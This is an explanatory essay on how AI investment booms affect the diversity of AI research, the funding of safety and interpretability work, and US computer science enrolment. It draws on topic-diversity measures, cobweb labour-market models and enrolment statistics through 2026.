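If companies hire the most influential researchers, they may also decide which ideas get attention. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure whether the field had become less varied. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a site where scientists post work before journals publish it, and picked out the ones about AI. A program then grouped words that tend to appear together into topics. After removing vague topics, they had 557 left and an estimate of how much of each paper was about each one.

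They measured diversity in three ways. *Balance* depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics. *Weitzman diversity* depends on how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. The *Rao–Stirling index* combines both by summing pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the topics' shares of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. It can be read as the average distance between two papers picked at random.

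Suppose a field has three topics. Two kinds of neural network are close together, at a distance of 0.2, and symbolic logic is 0.9 from each of them. If researchers move from logic to neural networks, the measures change as follows:

| | A third of papers on each topic | 45%, 45% and 10% on logic |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (chance that two random papers are on different topics) | 67% | 59% |
| Weitzman diversity | Unchanged | Unchanged |
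| Rao–Stirling index | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Balance falls only a little, but the Rao–Stirling index drops by 45%, because the topic losing papers is the one least like the others. Weitzman diversity does not change as long as somebody still works on logic.

In the real data, balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity levelled off earlier. The paper's title poses narrowing as a question, but "stagnation" describes this evidence better. AI research was still growing very fast in those years, however, so without an increase in variety, most new researchers were going into existing topics.

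Research that involved companies was less diverse than other research on every measure, even in samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on recommendation systems, advertising, language and the efficient use of graphics chips. Universities did more work on health, law and ethics.

The difference is much less certain when comparing individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 versions of that test on 188 companies, universities and other institutions, and only five gave an effect clearly distinguishable from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, in the same group as Google and Microsoft. This could be because companies influence the universities they recruit from and work with, or because leading researchers everywhere find the same problems exciting.

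Their data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Language models have since spread through the whole field, but counting the papers that mention them would be a poor substitute for these measures. The count would combine papers that have little in common except the tool, such as one that uses a language model to read hospital records and another that uses one to find flaws in software.

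### Success, hardware or money

Researchers may simply follow what works. Neural networks won the photograph-recognition contest in 2012, before most of the venture money arrived, and have since done things that older methods could not. The diversity of AI research also rose between 2012 and 2017, when investment in AI startups was growing quickly. If money always narrowed research, diversity should have fallen in those years.

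A method can work better than its rivals partly because it suits the equipment people already have. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the *hardware lottery* in a 2020 essay. The main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but fast enough hardware only arrived decades later, in the form of chips designed for video games. Once neural networks ran well on those chips, investors paid for better chips, software and data, all of which made neural networks work better. Hooker's example of a method that probably lost out is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects that Google researchers found hard to run efficiently on chips built for more conventional networks.

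Hooker's argument implies that success is not a neutral test of an idea, because an idea without suitable hardware is never tested fairly. The losing ideas were not necessarily better, though. Symbolic AI had its own hardware, the Lisp machine, and still disappointed its customers.

Sensible individual choices can also add up to a worse result for the field. Suppose a young researcher has a 30% chance of a publishable result with the popular method and a 10% chance with a neglected one. The popular method is the safer career choice. But if a thousand people are already using it, someone else would probably have found the same result within months, while the neglected result might not appear for years. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers neglect alternatives for a similar reason, since they gain little personally from keeping those alternatives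 available to everyone else.

Investors have more influence over researchers' choices when experiments are expensive. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author grew much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Academics can therefore still publish on whatever they like, but few can test an idea at full scale unless a company agrees. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes one exception, Masakhane, a volunteer network that builds tools for African languages by pooling the work of many small groups.

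Defenders of venture capital can reply that it also funds rivals to the dominant method, such as SSI and AMI Labs. Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer, founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. He has argued for years that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2026 investors gave him about $1 billion to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Public research agencies seldom spend that much on one dissenting view.

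The reply has limits, partly because SSI's round was only about 5% of what AI companies raised worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Discovery Loop's plan to automate research resembles what Anthropic calls "closing the loop". Much of the money for new labs therefore supports an approach that established labs are already pursuing. The rivals are also run by people who became famous through deep learning, and SSI's new approach will run on the same chips as everyone else's. An investor that makes chips has little reason to fund an idea that does not need them. Because SSI publishes almost nothing, its research adds to the variety of ideas being tried, but other scientists cannot yet build on it.

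The evidence fits a modest version of the claim, in which deep learning's success drew researchers to it and money then made it harder to do anything else at the largest scale. To measure the effect of money separately, researchers could use the method Gompers and Lerner applied to prices, and test whether work on the topics investors favour grew faster after venture funds received extra money for reasons unrelated to AI. If it did, funding would be the likely cause.

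### Safety and interpretability research

AI safety research is a useful test of whether the AI boom deprived less commercial topics of researchers, because much of it has no obvious customer. Stephen McAleese, who keeps a count of the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2025, 600 of them on technical research, up from a total of 400 in 2022. The field therefore grew by a factor of 2.75 in three years, while US venture investment in AI grew by a factor of 2.5. Both counts are rough, and the later one may include organisations that the earlier one missed, but they are not evidence that the boom deprived safety research of people.

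Many of these people work at frontier labs, so investors pay for their research indirectly. Outside the labs, most of the money has come from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, the largest such funder, asked for proposals in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That is less than 0.02% of what US AI companies raised from venture investors that year.

Venture firms fund safety research when they see a product in it. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and a company could use it to find out why a model fails. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026. The 2026 round alone was nearly four times Open Philanthropy's $40 million. Researchers who study whether a future model might deceive its makers have fewer buyers for their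 results, though a lab or a government might pay for the tests.

The total also depends on what counts as safety research. SSI says that safety is its purpose, and NVIDIA describes its goal as AI that is "powerful and robustly aligned". Safety research looks very well funded if SSI's $5 billion is included and poorly funded if it isn't. People outside the company can't tell which picture is more accurate without knowing how its researchers spend their time.

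Researchers inside a company may also have less freedom to publish bad news about its products. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Jurowetzki and colleagues use the case to argue that universities need to keep enough AI researchers to study such questions independently. One dispute cannot show how often companies suppress research. Gebru also had support within the company, where nearly 2,700 of Google's own staff had signed a letter on her behalf by February 2021.

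## How booms change what students choose to study

An experienced researcher can move to a startup within weeks, but a student who chooses a subject because of a boom usually needs about four years to graduate, and the boom may be over by then. Economists have long used this delay to explain swings in the number of engineers. It also helps explain the swings in computer science, except for the first one, but it probably explains only part of the fall that began in 2025.

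### The cobweb model

In a *cobweb model*, students respond to today's wages but graduate years later, so supply overshoots. The economist Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied the idea to the US engineering market from 1948 to 1972.

Suppose the starting wage, in thousands of dollars, is 120 minus the number of new graduates, in thousands. The number of students who enrol, also in thousands, is 20 plus half the starting wage at the time. The market is steady when 53,300 people graduate and earn $66,700, because that wage attracts another 53,300. A boom then raises the 120 to 150. The wage rises to $96,700, and 68,300 students enrol. If the boom ends before they graduate, they earn $51,700, little more than half the wage that attracted them.

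| Cohort | Graduates | Starting wage |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates before the boom | 53,300 | $66,700 |
| Graduates during the boom | 53,300 | $96,700 |
| Enrolled during the boom, graduates after it | 68,300 | $51,700 |
| Next cohort | 45,800 | $74,200 |
| The one after | 57,100 | $62,900 |

The low wage discourages students in the next cohort, which is then too small. That cohort earns a high wage, which attracts too many students again. After the boom, each swing is half as large as the one before, because an extra $1,000 in pay attracts only 500 more students. If it attracted 1,000 more, the swings would stay the same size, and above that they would grow.

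A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. The model tracked first-year enrolment closely. Research and development spending mattered, as did engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' earnings.

### Students who look ahead

Students in the cobweb model never learn from earlier cohorts. A student who knows that past booms ended in a glut should expect to earn less than today's graduates. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment in engineering was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, as Freeman would expect. But their data also fitted a model in which students partly forecast future demand.

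Looking ahead makes a large difference in the example above:

| What students expect during the boom | Number who enrol | Wage if the boom ends | Wage if it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's wage will continue | 68,300 | $51,700 | $81,700 |
| The boom will certainly last | 63,300 | $56,700 | $86,700 |
| The boom has an even chance of lasting | 58,300 | $61,700 | $91,700 |
| The boom will certainly end | 53,300 | $66,700 | $96,700 |

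In every row except the top one, students also consider how many others will enrol. Those who think the boom has a 50% chance of lasting still earn $5,000 less than the steady wage if it ends, a third of the loss in the cobweb model. Students who graduate into a bad market may therefore have made a sensible choice that turned out badly.

In Ryoo and Rosen's model, as described in a National Academies workshop report, pay depends on the total number of engineers, not just the latest class. This makes wages steadier. If new graduates normally make up 5% of the profession, a class 28% larger than usual adds only 1.4% to the number of engineers. Companies can also recruit abroad. According to another National Academies report, temporary visas for skilled workers, which the United States expanded in 1990, let the supply of engineers adjust within about a year, so cycles are shorter and wages change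 less.

Enrolment figures alone can't show how far ahead students look. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that a cobweb model fitted people's choice of occupation almost as well as a rational expectations model, though the two gave very different results in simulations. According to *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations*, the number of people entering a profession can rise and fall in cycles even when everyone forecasts wages rationally.

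### Two earlier busts in computer science

The number of US bachelor's degrees in computer science peaked in 1986 and again in about 2004, and fell steeply after each peak. Eric Roberts argues in *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science* (2016) that the two falls had different causes. He chaired the computer science department at Wellesley College when the first fall began and was a professor at Stanford during the second.

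Personal computers and well-paid jobs attracted students to computer science in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Student demand roughly doubled between 1975 and 1979, growing by 15% to 20% a year, while the number of computer science professors with doctorates rose from 805 to 837. American and Canadian universities produced 248 new PhDs in computer science in 1979. Fewer than 100 chose academic careers, although universities had more than 650 posts to fill. Companies were hiring professors as well as the students who might have replaced them.

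From about 1984, most departments limited entry to computer science, and Berkeley accepted only students with perfect grades. The boom seems to have ended the growth in student numbers by drawing away people who would have taught the subject. By 1994 the number of degrees was 42% below its peak. Roberts insists in *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* that a loss of interest did not start the fall. The expert-systems companies collapsed too late to explain it, and a cobweb model, in which a glut of graduates discourages new students, does not fit because jobs were still plentiful.

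Roberts blames the second fall on the internet crash and a popular but false belief that all technology jobs were about to move to India and China. In February 2007 he told a scientific meeting that the United States had more computing jobs than at the height of the internet boom and too few qualified people to fill them, according to *Computer science trouble lies in education, not jobs, professor says* (2007). The number of degrees did not start rising again until 2009. The cobweb model predicts a shortage of graduates after a glut, though the story about jobs moving abroad probably made this shortage worse.

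### What the internet boom did to later earnings

In the cobweb model, the unlucky cohort earns less because it is too large. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, found a different kind of loss among French workers who joined the internet boom. They studied managers and professionals using payroll records from 1994 to 2015 that follow one worker in 24. The share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17% to 31% during the boom, then fell back to 19%. Few people switched in from other industries, so the boom mostly changed where young people started their careers.

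Hombert and Matray compared people who started in technology with similar people who started in other industries at the same time:

| Started work | Starting pay in technology, compared with other industries | Pay by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | About the same or slightly higher | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the boom | Slightly lower | No lower |

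Over their first fifteen years, those who started during the boom earned about 4% less in total, or €18,000 in the prices of 2000.

Hombert and Matray conclude that people who started in technology during the boom fell behind because the skills they learned went out of date quickly. People in technical jobs fell behind, but managers in the same industry did not. Lost jobs and missed promotions explained almost none of the gap. Weaker workers joining during the boom are an unlikely explanation, because people who started in 1994 to 1996 could not have foreseen the boom and ended up just as far behind. Lasting weak demand for technology workers is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have hurt people who started after the crash, and they caught up.

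Hombert and Matray (2026), in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, report that during the boom, money went disproportionately to companies whose workers later suffered the largest falls in productivity. Investors therefore seem to have made the damage from outdated skills worse. But Hombert and Matray do not claim that the boom itself made skills go out of date faster, since rapid technical change may have both attracted investors and made old skills useless.

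The records leave out people who moved abroad and founders who paid themselves only in dividends, so some of the boom's biggest winners may be missing. They also cover only one country and one boom. AI skills could go out of date just as fast, since methods change every few months, but a graduate who joins a lab in 2026 may learn things that stay useful.

Few studies connect a narrative directly to students' choices. Hombert and Matray cite one by Choi, Lou and Mukherjee, who found that highly visible, successful companies in an industry influence which subjects students choose, and that wages in that industry tend to be lower afterwards. This pattern is consistent with students treating a few famous successes as typical.

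### The fall that began in 2025

The number of students in four-year computer science programmes at US colleges rose 56% between 2018 and 2024, from 148,886 to 232,539. It then fell 11% to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* puts the fall at 8.1%. Both articles use data from the National Student Clearinghouse, which tracks nearly all US universities, but they may define the subject differently. Even a fall of 8.1% was the largest in one year for any subject since at least 2020.

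The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that the decline continued this autumn. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor’s Programs*, part of its yearly Taulbee Survey, examines 83 departments in universities that award doctorates more closely.

| Group | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New computer science majors, 83 departments | 2024 to 2025 | −12.9% |
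| All computer science undergraduates, same departments | 2024 to 2025 | −4.1% |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees, same departments | 2024 to 2025 | +12.8% |
| Computing students, four-year colleges | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | −12.4% |
| Computing students, two-year colleges | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | −12.3% |
| Computing students, graduate level | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | −10.4% |
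| All US students | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | +0.2% |

If the 12.4% fall applies to MarketWatch's figure for 2025, about 181,000 students remain in four-year programmes. That is 22% below the peak but still well above the level of 2018. The number of degrees reached a record in 2025 because those graduates had enrolled about four years earlier, when technology companies were hiring eagerly. At Stanford the decline has already reached graduation. The university awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than the year before, a fall of almost 14%, according to Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

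The *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports a 1.2% rise in new bachelor's students when it includes more departments and the related fields of computer engineering and information, although other counts show a sharp drop. Some students may have moved to a related field, or enrolment may have been stronger in the added departments.

Enrolment can also fall while many students still want to enrol, as it did in the 1980s. Applications to Berkeley's computing programmes rose by nearly 25% between 2020 and 2025, despite a slight dip in the last two years, according to California magazine. Berkeley's computer science programme admits only 6% of applicants, so its enrolment depends on how many students it can teach.

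Colleges also respond to booms late. Dartmouth opened a $200 million building expansion for computer science in 2022, a year after the number of majors peaked. The number has since fallen 19%, MarketWatch reports. Several departments that rushed to hire teachers now have too many, and a college cannot easily move a tenured computer scientist to another subject.

### Fear of AI and the pull of AI money

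US venture investment in AI almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, but fewer students were choosing computer science by the end of that period. If this investment attracted undergraduates to computer science as a whole, other factors must have deterred more of them.

Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, named two causes to MarketWatch: a belief that AI will write more of the code, and large layoffs at technology companies. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that companies have slowed hiring of entry-level developers as AI agents do more of the work. Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* cites a survey in which 64% of computer science students who were pessimistic about their careers gave generative AI as a reason. Because the figure covers only pessimistic students, it is weak evidence of widespread fear.

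These causes are hard to separate. Companies hired heavily in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, and began large layoffs in late 2022, before AI could do much programming. A record class then graduated in 2025. A cobweb model would predict a fall in enrolment after that even without ChatGPT. But a student who avoids programming because AI may do it by 2030 is looking ahead in the way Ryoo and Rosen described, and the rapid progress of coding agents in 2025 and 2026 makes that a reasonable worry.

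Graduate enrolment figures are a poor test of either explanation. Total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26% in 2025 at the universities the Computing Research Association followed, partly because of visa problems and partly because unusually large earlier classes had finished. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites the cost of a degree and new limits on federal loans.

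Some evidence suggests that AI attracts students even as fewer choose programming. Computer science enrolment across the University of California fell in 2025 for the first time since the internet crash, but it rose at San Diego, then the only campus with an AI major, according to GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. The newsletter techunpacked reports that about one in five applicants to San Diego's computer science department now want the AI major. The comparison is only suggestive, because San Diego may differ from the other campuses in other ways.

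Similarly, the number of new computer science majors at Northwestern University has started to fall, but so many students from other subjects want to learn about AI that the department is trying to hire three more professors. A psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University told the Associated Press that her AI minor was "giving me an edge". Students like her want AI skills for some other career, so their choices may have little to do with where investors put their money.

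Colleges are creating AI degrees quickly. The University of North Texas started a bachelor's degree in AI this autumn (DeMotte, 2026, *What's it like to major in AI?*). GovTech's *Connecticut Colleges Add AI Degrees, Certificates to Meet Demand* (2026) lists new programmes at Yale, Quinnipiac and Central Connecticut State. In Beijing, 43 colleges and vocational schools added 100 programmes this year, and AI was among the most popular new subjects (Chen, 2026, *AI in spotlight among Beijing's new college majors*). New degrees show what colleges expect students to want, and computer science departments may have already taught many of the courses.

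Colleges have changed their names to follow fashion before. Neumont University, a small college in Salt Lake City, became the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and dropped "Computer Science" from its name in 2025, much as companies added and later removed ".com". It said the second change reflected a wider range of courses.

Interest in AI itself may also be slipping. Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026) surveyed 463 school students in 2025 and 677 in 2026. The share whose main interest was computer science or AI fell from 42.3% to 27.9%, and AI lost more than any other single subject. All the students belonged to the company's network, so the result may not hold for other students.

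### Choosing a research area

In the 63 departments followed by the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, doctoral applications from abroad rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones by 44%. But the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025. Departments in the wider survey received about 47,000 applications and made about 6,000 offers, so a lack of places or money probably limited numbers more than a lack of interest. Applications overstate the number of applicants, because most people apply to several universities.

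AI and machine learning were the largest group of specialties among new PhDs in 2025. Most of those graduates chose their topics before ChatGPT appeared, so this is weak evidence of how the present boom affects what students study.

The best-known case of students avoiding a promising area had little to do with investors. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks and turned to methods such as the support vector machine, which had a tidier mathematical theory and worked well on the small datasets of the time. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2003), by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reports that the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference had pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks,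 has said that his students were reluctant to study them because they worried about finding jobs.

The conference organisers had found only a correlation, which weaker papers on neural networks may explain. Bengio's account comes from someone whose approach eventually succeeded, and students who ignored similar advice and spent years on a method that never worked are less likely to be interviewed. The advice may have been sensible, since neural networks needed more data and faster chips than most universities had. Few venture investors were funding AI at the time, so reviewers and hiring committees can evidently push students towards the same topics without investors.

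Students quickly returned to neural networks once these started beating other methods. Stanford's course on using them to recognise images had 150 students in 2015, 330 in 2016 and 750 in 2017. Language models later had a similar effect on researchers. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva et al., 2023) analysed about 17,000 papers and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were new to the topic and came from parts of computer science other than language processing. First authors in computer science are often students. Better results, more jobs and more investment all arrived at about the same time, and any of them could have caused this rush into the area.

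### How investors' preferences reach students

Venture investors' preferences reach students mainly through the startups they fund and the large technology companies that compete with those startups for staff. In the Taulbee Survey, 61% of new US computing PhDs whose jobs were known went into industry in 2025, so most students have reason to care which skills companies want.

One way a boom can influence what students study is through their advisers, because a doctoral student often works on whatever the adviser has money to study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of those whose funding they could trace, 58% had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed anyone's topic, because companies may have chosen professors who were already doing work they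 liked.

Grants can also support unfashionable research. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies largely on public money, began funding a small programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton. The programme helped keep a group of researchers working on them when few others were interested. Companies also pay students directly. Nvidia, for example, offers doctoral fellowships of up to $60,000 with an internship, which gives applicants a reason to choose topics that suit its chips.

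Interns use a company's data and computers to work on its problems, and a successful internship often leads to a job offer, so students have a reason to choose a topic the company cares about before they apply. Students can also influence companies. George Dahl and Navdeep Jaitly, two of Hinton's doctoral students, took neural networks for speech recognition to Microsoft and Google as interns in 2010 and 2011, before most investors had heard of the method.

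The computing power needed for the most fashionable work may push students away from it. In 2023, PhD students at the University of Michigan and their colleagues published *A PhD Student's Perspective on Research in NLP in the Era of Very Large Language Models*, a list of language research topics, because many young researchers were wondering what was left to study. They left out the development of large language models. The list is evidence of how students saw their options, but it does not show how many changed topic.

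Most evidence about these routes consists of personal accounts or correlations between funding and topics. A better test would follow students at a university that allocates scarce computing time by lottery. If the winners moved towards studying large models and similar students who lost did not, access to computing would be the likely reason.

### AI safety fellowships

Fellowships give students and recent graduates a quick way into AI safety research. MATS, a programme that began in 2021 and runs in Berkeley and London, pairs them with established researchers for a few months. Anthropic announced its own fellowship in December 2024, paying fellows $2,100 a week plus about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $10,000 would keep five chips running all month, which is enough to study an existing model but not to train a comparable one.

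Organisers of AI safety fellowships say that applications have grown quickly, for what could be several reasons. Some applicants are worried about the dangers of AI and would apply whatever investors were doing. Others may want a route into a frontier lab, where early employees have become rich on paper. A new graduate who can't find a programming job may also apply because the fellowship pays, so the same application can reflect both fear of AI and the attraction of AI money. Adding up applications across programmes overstates the number of people interested, because one person can apply to several.

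MATS has relied heavily on philanthropy, while Anthropic funds its fellowship with money from investors and customers. Researchers could learn more about what a fellowship changes by asking applicants what they would do if they were turned down. Accepting someone who would otherwise join a lab to build models adds a person to safety research, while accepting someone who would study safety anyway does not.
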